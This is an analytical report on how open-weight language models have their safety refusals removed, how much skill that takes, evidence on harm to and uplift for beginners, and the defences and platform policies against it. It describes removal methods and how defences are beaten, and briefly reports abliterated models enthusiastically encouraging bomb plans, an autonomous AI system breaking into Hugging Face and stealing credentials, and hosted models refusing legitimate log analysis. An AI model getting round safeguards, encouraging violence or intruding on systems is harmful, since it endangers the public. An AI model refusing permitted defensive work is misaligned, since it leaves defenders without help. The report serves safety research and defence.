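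A company that hosts a model has most of the controls that a developer loses when it releases weights. The start-up uses some of them. A spokesperson told Wright that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Business customers can add their own restrictions through a moderation system, and the company says it is working on preventing violence. It had not introduced robust identity checks when SC Media described the service. Its co-founder justifies selling access by arguing that defenders must be able to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible".

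The October model also came with a promise not to store customers' prompts or its replies. This helps a security company testing its own systems, which would not want a record of its weaknesses on somebody else's computer. It also leaves the start-up with little to examine if a customer uses the model to cause serious harm.

People who rent an altered model depend on the seller, which can close, raise its prices or block their accounts. A downloaded model keeps working, even without an internet connection. Someone planning a crime might well accept a weaker model and a more awkward installation to avoid giving a company their name and card number.

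Others sell to criminals directly. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found an uncensored AI service on sale by subscription on a hacking forum. Buyers of such services can't easily tell whether they are getting an altered open-weight model or a mainstream chatbot with a jailbreak in front of it, in which case nobody has removed a safeguard. An earlier study that Lin and colleagues cite examined 212 malicious AI services and identified only eight underlying models, so most sellers had evidently put a new name on something that already existed.

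### Could an AI agent do the work?

An AI coding agent takes a goal in ordinary language, writes and runs code, reads any error messages and tries again. In principle, someone who understands neither fine-tuning nor direct editing could ask an agent to alter a model and return later for the result.

There is little evidence that beginners can remove safeguards with the help of a coding agent. Axolotl's developers wrote its documentation for coding agents to support ordinary fine-tuning, usually by people who have some idea of what they want. No published study appears to have tested whether beginners with an agent could remove a safeguard, or whether the altered model was any good.

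The way coding agents work gives some reason to expect that they lower the skill needed. Unfamiliar error messages stop the technician on the skill scale, and coding agents are especially good at interpreting them. An agent could also type the commands that keep the office worker from starting. Hidden damage to the model would remain a problem, because the user would still have to suspect it.

The agent may also refuse to strip the safeguards from another model, because most people use agents that run on hosted models, which have safeguards of their own. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents refuse, either. An agent that never refused would probably have to run on an altered model itself, and someone who already has an altered model has less reason to make another.

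### Who still needs the tools?

The table lists each route under the lowest skill level that would probably be enough to use it. The levels apply to getting a model that mostly complies, not to getting correct answers, which no route guarantees.

| Route | Skill level | Hardware the user needs | Whom the user relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a one-command tool | Command-line user | Enough to alter the model, owned or rented | The tool's maintainers |
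| Downloading an altered model | Command-line user, or ordinary user with a menu-driven program | A home computer, for small models | A producer, and usually a redistributor |
| Building an application on an altered model | Script adapter | A home computer, or none if the model is hosted | A producer or a hosting company |
| Using a website or messaging bot | Ordinary user | Any phone or computer | Whoever runs the service |
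| Asking an AI agent to alter a model | Unknown, possibly ordinary user | Enough to alter the model, owned or rented | The agent's developer |

These placements are inferred from how the products work, because none of the studies observed people using them. The downloading row is the least certain. The office worker could easily run a small model through a program with menus, but someone who has never done it before might not be able to pick a suitable file from several thousand in half a dozen formats. A single message from a friend or someone on a forum can tell them which one to choose.

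The office worker gained little from the one-command tool, because a website or messaging bot is easier to use and an altered model was already available to run behind it. The technician gained more, and can now alter a model that nobody else has altered yet or avoid trusting a stranger's file. Experienced producers probably gained the most, because the tool saves them time and helps them keep up with new releases, which also benefits everyone who downloads or rents their models.

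## Does a model that never refuses make an unskilled person more dangerous?

A model that never refuses probably makes an unskilled person somewhat more dangerous, though by less than its willingness to answer suggests. The danger increases most when the text itself is harmful, as with a threat or a scam message, or when the model can complete the task on a computer, and least when the user still has to do difficult work by hand. This is partly inference, because no published trial appears to have compared beginners using an altered model with beginners using the original.

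### Willing and able

In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) measured compliance and competence separately. They gave three small open-weight models 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing faulty code, and 10 requests that a model should refuse. They then suppressed the refusal direction while the models were running, which resembles abliteration but leaves the weights unchanged.

| Average across the three models | Original | Refusal direction suppressed |
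|---|---|---|
| Unsafe compliance with harmful requests | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Share of security tasks refused | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Score on security tasks | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The models became much more willing to answer harmful requests but hardly any better at security work. The experiment measured compliance on harmful requests and competence on legitimate ones. It did not test whether the harmful answers were correct, so it doesn't show that a model without refusals gives attackers poor help.

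Removing refusals could also do little to raise the security score. The original models had already attempted 83% of the security tasks, so most of their failures had some cause other than refusal.

The sample was also small. Three models each received ten harmful requests, and the number of unsafe replies rose from 3 to 14 out of 30. In a preliminary round with fewer prompts, the same change lowered the three models' security scores by 8 to 12 points, so the later gain of 4 points may be noise. When Isaac and Gervais suppressed several related directions together, unsafe compliance stayed at 0.10.

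Training the models on 240 examples of security work raised the score much more, to 0.87. Some of that gain may come from the models learning to phrase answers to fit the scoring rules. On four repair tasks that the researchers checked by running the code, one trained model passed two, up from one before training.

A second experiment used the same task to measure both willingness and ability. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked coding models to introduce a common security flaw into safe programs, to create training data for software that detects such flaws.

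| Size of model | Refusals before abliteration | Success after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | Almost none | 25% to 48% |
| 7 billion weights | 5% or 73%, depending on the set of programs | 89% to 90% |
| 14 billion weights | 100% | 88% to 97% |

After abliteration, all three models complied almost every time. The largest could already do the task, but its refusals had hidden this. The smallest had complied from the start and still failed more often than it succeeded. Removing a safeguard makes the most difference in a model that is good at the task, which is a reason to worry more about altered versions of highly capable models than about the small ones that make up most of those available.

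The two larger models had similar results, which suggests the task was fairly easy. The researchers ran all three models on an ordinary laptop. The output was a program with a weakness, which falls far short of a successful attack on somebody's system.

An unskilled user also has to decide whether to believe an answer, and altered models may make this harder. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found that two families of models used less language expressing doubt after abliteration. In one family, a measure of uncertain wording fell by 63%, but the models' numerical confidence ratings did not move in a consistent direction across the study. An expert may notice a confidently worded mistake, but a beginner has less knowledge to check the answer against.

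### What the terrorism pilot measured

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology, tested 27 models in a 2026 pilot. Its requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on its list, and it graded nearly 2,500 replies, or about 92 per model. Each request was a single question, with no follow-up and no jailbreak.

Models refused outright in 57% of replies. In another 15%, they began with a warning and then answered. About a third of all replies gave real help towards violence beyond what an ordinary search would return. Compliance was 17% when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed the same request was for research.

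Two of the 27 were altered models that other people had published, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. This is close to what Alice found in its tests of altered models, although two models are too few to establish a typical rate. The percentages measure compliance, not how many of the answers were correct.

The pilot also tested the common objection that people could find the same information with a search engine. An automated agent ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could find in a similar time. Tech Against Terrorism then graded how much each model's answer added to those results. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information, and nine gave technically accurate material that someone could act on.

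That is a serious result, but it provides little evidence about the effect of removing safeguards. Only two of the models were altered, so at least 13 of the 15 still had their original safeguards. A model also counted if it gave just one such answer, however many poor ones it gave.

Comparing the models with a competent searcher may understate their value to a beginner, who would probably find less online. But a beginner is also less able to tell which of a model's answers are accurate. A grader can judge whether instructions are accurate by reading them, but would have to watch people use them to learn whether a beginner could follow them.

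Testing only single questions probably made the ordinary models look safer than they are, since many users would rephrase a request after a refusal. The altered models already complied with almost every request, so longer conversations would mainly show whether follow-up questions made their answers more useful.

### Is information what attackers lack?

Sceptics doubt that a model that never refuses makes an unskilled person more dangerous. Much of what a chatbot can tell an attacker was already in books and on websites, and violent groups have generally preferred cheap, simple and reliable methods. Many attackers used knives and vehicles while governments worried about terrorists using weapons of mass destruction. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but never demonstrated a serious ability to use them. Presumably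 it lacked practical skill more than information.

Research institutes that study terrorism mostly expect AI to have a gradual effect. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use whatever AI is widely available, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Hudson Institute, in a study of Islamic State's use of AI, finds that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens more likely ones, such as producing propaganda and planning operations. It adds that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects.

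Terrorists' preference for simple tools can also be used to argue against the sceptics, because an altered model on a private computer is cheap and easy to use, and no company can see the conversation or close the account. This is a good reason to expect violent people to use such models, but a weaker reason to expect more elaborate attacks. A group that likes simple methods would probably use the model for writing, translation and research on targets, and still avoid any weapon that is hard to make.

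Tech Against Terrorism replies that a model could make a harmless person dangerous gradually, over weeks of conversation, rather than through the one decisive answer that sceptics imagine. It might clear up a misunderstanding one day and settle a doubt on another, without any single answer looking important.

The model may also encourage the person. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a plan to build a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm. He worries about the effect on someone who has no other social contact. A person needs no expertise to be encouraged, so a lack of skill doesn't prevent this effect. Hosted models can encourage people too, as GPT-4o did, but their developers can withdraw them.

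Evidence that models that never refuse make unskilled people more dangerous is still mostly anecdotal. Hunter described how the models behave but did not measure their effect on anyone. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. The number of cases doesn't show how much difference the AI made, because that depends on what the attackers would have done without it.

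### Trials with beginners

Trials can answer the question more directly by comparing beginners who are given AI with beginners who have none. Three reports describe such trials, all using AI models from 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested them on biology problems on a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested people with different levels of skill on cybersecurity challenges.

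| Trial | Participants | Safeguards | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Safety classifiers off | 5.2% completed the main tasks with AI and 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | On | Accuracy of about 5% without AI and over 17% with it |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | On | Mostly no statistically significant improvement |

The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, and its tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, a co-author explained why the team ran the trial. One of OpenAI's models had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether that ability would help a beginner in the laboratory.

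AI access helped a little, at most. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and more of them grew cells. But only 4 of 77 people with AI completed the main sequence, compared with 5 of 76 without it. The models often suggested the wrong materials for one task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because watching somebody handle equipment teaches a beginner things that written instructions can't.

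So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large improvement therefore seems unlikely for those models, but a modest one is quite possible.

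AI made a much bigger difference when the whole task was on a computer. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, beginners with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better on their own than beginners did using them.

The beginners were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. A single confident mistake could ruin a plan with many steps, but it would lose only one mark on a multiple-choice test.

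In the cybersecurity trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned, AI seemed to help novices most with getting started. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, novices' completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI, compared with 5 points for more technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

None of these trials was designed to test altered models. Hong and colleagues used hosted models without the usual safety classifiers, but the models presumably still had their trained refusals. In the computer-based biology trial, nearly 90% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, so removing them might have changed little. In the cybersecurity trial, however, half the AI users met refusals, and 40% of those users had to make at least three further attempts. An altered model would have saved them some time and perhaps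 kept a few from giving up.

The trials may also understate what beginners can do now. Michigan Public cites an estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best hosted ones. If so, the best open-weight models of late 2026 should be at least as capable as the hosted models in these trials, and removing their safeguards can leave most of that ability intact. Better models would probably help most with the computer-based work, but they may do less for someone who has never kept cells alive in a laboratory.

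### A comparison with rented attacks

Denial-of-service attacks are an older example, from cybercrime, of a harmful activity that no longer requires skill. They flood a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Setting one up used to take some technical knowledge, but customers can now rent one from a website called a booter. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, report that subscriptions start at a few dollars and that about $20 buys a month of unlimited use.

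Booters are responsible for hundreds of thousands of attacks a year. Many of their customers are thought to be minors, whose targets include school exams and opponents in online games. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes and is too weak to shut down a major site, though some attacks do serious harm. Booters made attacking easy, which led to a great many small attacks by people who could not have managed them alone.

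Altered models could have a similar effect on fraud and harassment, where a mediocre result is often good enough. But a booter carries out the attack for its customer, whereas a chatbot generally produces text that the user still has to act on. The booter's customer can also see at once whether the target has gone offline, while someone with a page of technical instructions may not discover the errors in it until much later, if ever.

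The comparison also fails on how easily the activity can be stopped. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes how these businesses depend on advertising, hosting and payment services, all of which others can disrupt. Even so, police action has had only a temporary effect. After police seized the addresses of 48 of the largest booters in December 2022, more than half came back, typically within a day. Worldwide attacks fell by 20% to 40%, but for no more than about six weeks. Sellers of hosted altered models have similar weak points, but people who already have a model on their own computer don't depend on a seller.

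Cheap, ready-made services may also explain why unskilled criminals have shown limited interest in AI. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that people with little skill got more from existing scripts than from AI coding tools, and that AI mostly helped criminals who could already program. They also think others have exaggerated the role of jailbroken models in teaching people to hack, since newcomers value the company of other hackers as well as the knowledge.

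This is better evidence about what criminals do than any laboratory trial, but it covers an early period of adoption, and AI agents have improved quickly. Hughes and colleagues did see AI spreading in automated activities such as social media bots and romance scams. An agent that could take a criminal's request and carry out the whole attack would be much more like a booter.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's network in July, stole credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later attributed the incident to a combination of its own models, including one it had not yet released. The incident shows how much of an attack AI can now carry out without step-by-step human help, although the intruder was not an altered open-weight model directed by a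 beginner.

### Who has a good reason to want one?

Hugging Face's response to the intrusion also shows why defenders may want a model that refuses less. Its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, and at first they gave the logs to hosted AI models. According to Fortune, these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

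The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, so they did not have to send stolen credentials or other sensitive data to an outside company. They finished an analysis in hours that would usually have taken days.

As far as Hugging Face's account shows, GLM-5.2 was an ordinary open-weight model, and nobody had to remove its safeguards. The incident therefore supports having a capable open-weight model ready more than it supports altering one. Hugging Face recommends that other defenders have one ready, and says it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

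Security testers, who have to imitate attackers, run into similar refusals. A refusal can also mislead them about what a model can do. If Carleo and colleagues had tested only the original versions of their coding models, the largest would have looked the least able to produce the flaw. Hunter told NPR that police may use altered models to simulate possible terrorist attacks, and Noam Schwartz of Alice also sees legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and catching criminals.

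Some of these users could manage without removing refusals completely. In the experiment by Isaac and Gervais, telling the models that the security work was authorised reduced refusals from 17% to 11%, the same reduction as suppressing the refusal direction. Unsafe compliance did not rise. The differences amount to only a few replies, and a criminal could make the same claim, but an honest tester loses nothing by trying this before removing safeguards.

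Others object to the restrictions on principle. Weidmann, Heretic's developer, compares AI models to search engines and says that criminals will use the models because they are tools. He dislikes that a "very small set of entities" decides what people may ask, and told NPR that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

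His worry about unequal access is reasonable. Anthropic, for example, reserves the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. There are good security reasons for this, but it leaves a company deciding whom to trust. People also have ordinary reasons to resent refusals, such as wanting to write violent fiction or discuss a sensitive political subject without a lecture.

The comparison with a search engine is less convincing, because a search engine doesn't usually write a plan for its user, correct it and praise it. People can object to needless refusals without wanting help with building a weapon. Abliteration is a crude remedy for their complaint, since it weakens the refusals most people would want to keep along with the ones that annoy them. A model trained by its developer to refuse fewer harmless requests would suit many of these users just as well, but not those who, like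 Weidmann, object to the developer making that choice at all.

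## Can developers make removal require expertise again?

Developers who want a model to keep refusing harmful requests after release have to build the protection into its weights, because they control nothing else once people have downloaded it. In laboratory tests, they can already make current removal tools fail. A beginner then needs an expert's help again, though perhaps only until an expert improves the tools. Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so anyone who wants it must find specialist material and train the model on it.

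How much skill removal requires depends on which of the five parts of the job a defence makes users do themselves. An extra hour of computing would hardly bother the IT-support technician on the skill scale, but the technician would be stuck if the program's only method stopped working.

### Spreading refusal through a longer answer

Most chat models refuse in much the same way, with a short apology at the start of the reply. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* that this similarity makes refusals easy to remove. If all refusals look alike, the model may produce them from one concentrated signal, which a tool can find and delete.

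They therefore trained models to give longer refusals. Each refusal starts with a neutral description of the subject, then declines the request and explains what is wrong with it. GPT-4o wrote such replies to 4,289 harmful requests, and they added 5,711 ordinary questions and answers to keep the models useful. They trained three small models on the mixture, abliterated both the original and retrained versions, and asked each one 550 harmful questions. The table gives the share of questions refused before and after abliteration.

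| Model | Original version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 100% to 20.7% | 100% to 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 93.1% to 15.1% | 100% to 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 93.8% to 13.6% | 100% to 96.7% |

Abliteration also did more damage to the retrained models. The retrained Llama 2 lost 4.6 points on a general knowledge test, while the original lost 0.7. Refusal had probably become more entangled with the model's other abilities, so an attacker could no longer remove it cleanly. The retraining lowered each model's score on the same test by about one point. It also makes refusals wordier, which some users would find tiresome.

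A technician who runs a standard abliteration program on such a model finds that it still refuses and has to choose another method. But the experiment tested only the basic form of abliteration, which removes one direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not try to remove the refusals with an automated tool or by fine-tuning.

### Practising refusal while the direction is suppressed

Developers can also expose a model to the edit during training. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes an early version. The training software suppresses the refusal direction inside the model, shows it harmful requests, and adjusts the weights until it refuses anyway, so the model has to learn another way to produce the refusal. The direction can shift as the weights change, so the software remeasures it every four training steps.

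In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the direction only once, then switched the suppression on and off at random in different layers and at different points in the text. They also began some replies with harmful text to train the model to stop partway through an answer. Training took about 45 minutes per model on one data-centre graphics card.

Xie and colleagues tried this on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. When they suppressed the direction in the original Llama 3, it complied with 92.5% of harmful requests. After the new training, it complied with 0.2%. Ordinary refusal training on the same examples lowered the figure only to 83.5%, so the gain came from the practice and not just from seeing more refusals. Compliance fell from 78.9% to zero in Gemma, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% in Llama 2. They give no comparable figure for the fourth model,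 Mistral, which had complied with over a third of harmful requests before any attack.

The method also caused more needless refusals. The new Llama 3 refused 28.5% of a set of harmless requests that sounded alarming, compared with 20% for a version trained the same way without suppression. When the researchers suppressed the direction all the time instead of at random, the figure rose to 49.5%, and few developers would release a model that refuses half of such requests.

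Xie and colleagues also tried measuring the direction repeatedly, as the 2024 method does, and the attack then succeeded 75.8% of the time. Small differences in training evidently matter a lot, so a developer can't count on a published recipe working on a new model. Where the training does work, the default method fails and the user must find another, as with longer refusals. Xie and colleagues also didn't test fine-tuning.

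### One expert can update everyone's tool

An abliteration program has to locate the refusal direction before it can remove it, so a developer can try to make it find the wrong one. *Decoy Direction Optimization* describes how to plant a false signal in a few little-used parts of the model. Harmful requests activate this decoy much more strongly than the real refusal signal, so the program measures and removes the decoy and leaves the refusals in place. Adding the decoy takes about two minutes on one graphics card and doesn't require retraining the original weights.

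On the main test model, the decoy cut the success rate of basic abliteration from 85.1% to 1.8%, and that of a one-command tool given 200 attempts from 88.7% to 18%. Two of the six older, training-based defences in the same tests held basic abliteration below 7%, but the one-command tool still succeeded against them more than 80% of the time. A defence can therefore work against the attack its designers had in mind and still fail against the program that beginners use.

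The researchers then acted as a more skilled attacker who knew about the defence and revised the edit over eight rounds. This attacker got harmful answers from the decoy model up to 65% of the time. The three strongest trained defences performed about the same, at 58%, 60% and 75%. The attack also reduced the model's quality. By the eighth round, the decoy model's conversation score had fallen to 5.82 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for the unmodified original model.

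It took researchers to work out that attack, but if somebody built it into a one-command tool, removing the safeguards would take no more skill than before. The technician would install the update and type the same command.

Developers can't update the copies people already hold, so a defence has to survive every later version of the tools. How long a defence would last is an open question. Heretic's developer says he needed 90 minutes to remove the safeguards from one new Google model, but nothing suggests that Google had protected it in any of these ways. If a defence held up the toolmakers for a year, beginners could alter only older models during that time, but a delay of 90 minutes would make no difference.

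The decoy also works only if the attacker has no copy of the model without it, so developers would have to add it before the first release, and it cannot protect models already in circulation. The tests excluded fine-tuning, and the researchers describe the decoy as a way to make removal harder, not a guarantee against it.

### Resisting harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is harder to defend against than direct editing because it can change any weight in the model and doesn't depend on finding a particular signal. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) explains two approaches.

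One approach is to simulate the attack during safety training. The developer's software repeatedly simulates a short burst of harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The aim is for the model's refusals to survive the kind of training run a beginner might try, so that removing them would take more examples, better settings or more time.

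In the other approach, the developer links harmful and ordinary learning, so that whatever improves the model on harmful examples makes it worse at everything else. Anyone removing the safeguards would again have to check the result, because the finished model might comply with harmful requests but have lost much of its ability.

Neither idea has yet produced lasting protection. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers could consistently undo existing defences within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Someone with a toolkit that can run 100 steps can run 1,000 by waiting longer, so removing these defences takes time and a little money, but hardly any skill. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that fewer than 100 training examples could reverse "unlearning", training meant to suppress a model's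 dangerous knowledge. Kuo and colleagues found that some defences against fine-tuning did not stop direct editing either.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All these methods leave much dangerous knowledge in the model and are meant to keep people from reaching it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tried never teaching the model that knowledge. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion word fragments. One model learned from all the text, while for the others the team first filtered out biology text that might help someone make a weapon.

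The filter first checked each document against a list of specialist terms. It kept any document that contained fewer than two of them, which covered more than 90% of the collection. The strictest version removed all the others. A gentler version used a small AI classifier to review some of the suspect documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

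The team measured the effect with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They left out questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. On the harder form of the test, which did not show the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge and common sense were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

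The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on specialist text, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million word fragments. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose defences were added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it soon undid the rival defence, which scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful subjects. Filtering should therefore also keep people from accidentally weakening a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it for harmless purposes.

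Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't make a model's refusals any harder to remove. Someone can still run a one-command tool on the filtered model and get a version that answers everything. But very little of what it produces on the filtered subject will be true, and a beginner may not notice the errors.

Teaching the model what it lacks is the part of the job that toolkits help with least. The user has to collect specialist texts, decide which are reliable, train the model on them and check what it has learned. Computing is a minor obstacle, since each of the team's attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be the bottleneck. The dataset they used was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, yet it and its test questions had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous material would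 probably take more expertise to assemble, though nobody knows how much material an attacker would need.

One expert could still do this work for everyone by publishing the data or a finished model. Anyone with a toolkit could then reuse the data on the next filtered model. But a programmer who maintains an abliteration tool can't supply the data, because producing it requires knowledge of biology. Fewer people can therefore help a beginner, and most of them have no connection with the hobby.

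### Where ignorance falls short

A model that knows nothing about a danger may fail to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which other researchers filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data. Even after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving than models trained on unfiltered data. Those researchers suggested that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

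O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true of tendencies but not of precise facts. A model can produce an insult or agree to a harmful request without training on specialised text, so removing examples of such behaviour does little to reduce the ability and also weakens the model's understanding of that behaviour. Technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily reconstruct it. This explanation fits the results so far, but they offer it as a hypothesis.

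Once someone has removed a model's refusals, it doesn't matter whether the model can detect misuse, since it would answer anyway. The objection matters more for unaltered copies. If a filtered model doesn't detect that a question concerns a weapon, a user might get whatever help it can give without altering it.

That help could be considerable if the user supplies the missing documents. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. An AI agent with a search tool could fetch such papers itself. Adding the defence that scrambles harmful subjects made the models much worse at using the documents, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the documents and fine-tuned the model.

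O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model adds little. This argument is stronger for experts than for beginners, who may need the model to explain the paper. But beginners still have to know what to look for, which an unfiltered model could have told them.

The team also tried training models on false information about the subject, using Anthropic's model Claude to rewrite the specialist texts with errors. Adding this training gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because they could learn how such test questions tend to work even from incorrect biology.

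Filtering suits rare, specialised knowledge, which many kinds of misuse don't require. A developer can't remove what a model needs to write a scam message without also removing what it needs for ordinary persuasive writing. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that the programming skills that make a model commercially valuable also help attackers. Filtering would therefore do little to hinder a beginner using an altered model for fraud, harassment or much of cybercrime.

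The evidence also covers only one subject and comes from small, fairly weak models that weren't trained as chatbots. A far more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from general biology. Checking this is expensive because each test requires training another large model from scratch.

### How mature are the defences?

In late 2025 Bengio and colleagues called the technical protections for open-weight models immature. A year later, there are more protections and better tests, but the protections are still immature. The widest comparison so far is in *INSEP* (2026), by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The team tested seven defences, including one of its own, against five attacks on eight models with between 1 and 14 billion weights. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth supplies the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

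A low rate of harmful answers can be misleading, because a broken model gives few harmful answers too. One defence in the comparison almost eliminated harm on one model, which then refused 86% of harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues therefore multiplied three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- the harm avoided, averaged over the attacks;
- the worst of three measures of behaviour, namely whether replies are coherent, whether they address the question, and how often the model answers harmless requests;
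- the share of general knowledge that the model keeps.

Suppose a defence prevents 90% of the harm and preserves all of the model's knowledge, but makes the model refuse half of all harmless requests. It scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.45. The undefended models averaged 0.469, so by this measure the developer would have done slightly better without the defence.

Each of the six older defences scored below the undefended model on at least two of the eight models, and one did so on five. Their average scores ranged from 0.378 to 0.563, while the team's own defence averaged 0.799. The team's defence makes harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction that abliteration measures. Refusals then have to depend on something else, and subtracting that direction no longer removes the difference between the two kinds of request.

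Brugere and colleagues designed both the new defence and its test, which gave their defence an advantage. The older defences ran on their published settings, and tuning improved most of them, by up to 0.32 on one model, though none matched the new defence. More importantly, the comparison did not test fine-tuning or attackers who search for a new direction on the defended model. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, and the eight-round attack on the decoy suggests that the second could be serious.

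All the models in the comparison are much smaller than the most capable open-weight models. There is also little sign that developers have built effective defences against editing into the models they release, since newer models are not consistently harder to alter. Developers have made more progress in adopting filtering, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss. But O'Brien and colleagues found that the companies that mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they removed or how they checked that it worked.

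## What can platforms and governments do about the tools?

Platforms can make removal tools and altered models harder to find and slow the arrival of new ones, but they can't recall copies that people already have. They could probably raise the skill needed most by acting against services that host altered models, because customers who lost access would have to run a model themselves. The law mostly regulates the companies that develop models and rarely applies to the people who alter them.

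| Intervention | Who would need more skill | Legitimate users affected |
|---|---|---|
| A code host removes a one-command tool | Technicians, if nobody keeps the tool up to date elsewhere | Security testers and researchers who study refusal |
| A model hub removes altered models | Downloaders, who would have to find another source or run a tool | Security teams, researchers testing defences, novelists |
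| Redistributors stop compressing altered models | Owners of ordinary computers, who would have to compress the files themselves | Hobbyists with modest machines |
| A hosting service vets its customers or closes | Office workers, and anyone who wants a very large model | Security companies without their own hardware |
| Toolkit makers add safety checks | Beginners who rely on the default settings | Businesses whose training data resembles something harmful |

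The middle column is a judgement, since nobody seems to have measured what users do after a platform cuts them off.

### GitHub's test for harmful code

Heretic's code is on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub bars content that directly supports unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as malicious programs that attackers deliver through the site. It allows "dual-use" code, which both attackers and defenders can use, because publishing it "has educational value and provides a net benefit to the security community". The company drew the same distinction when the Financial Times asked about the newspaper's findings, according to The Irish Times.

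GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) introduced this approach to replace broader wording that people could have read as hostile to security research. Even when attackers are using dual-use code in a widespread campaign, GitHub usually requires people to log in to see it rather than trying to permanently remove every copy from the site.

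GitHub wrote these rules for malware and exploits. A program that removes refusals is neither, since it edits a file the user already has and doesn't break into anything. A separate GitHub rule bans projects designed for, or promoting, the use of AI to create sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or explicit images of people without their consent. GitHub judges each project in context, looking at how its makers configure it, describe it and support its users. A general removal tool with neutral documentation is presumably allowed, but the same code would be banned if its makers advertised it for making extremist propaganda.

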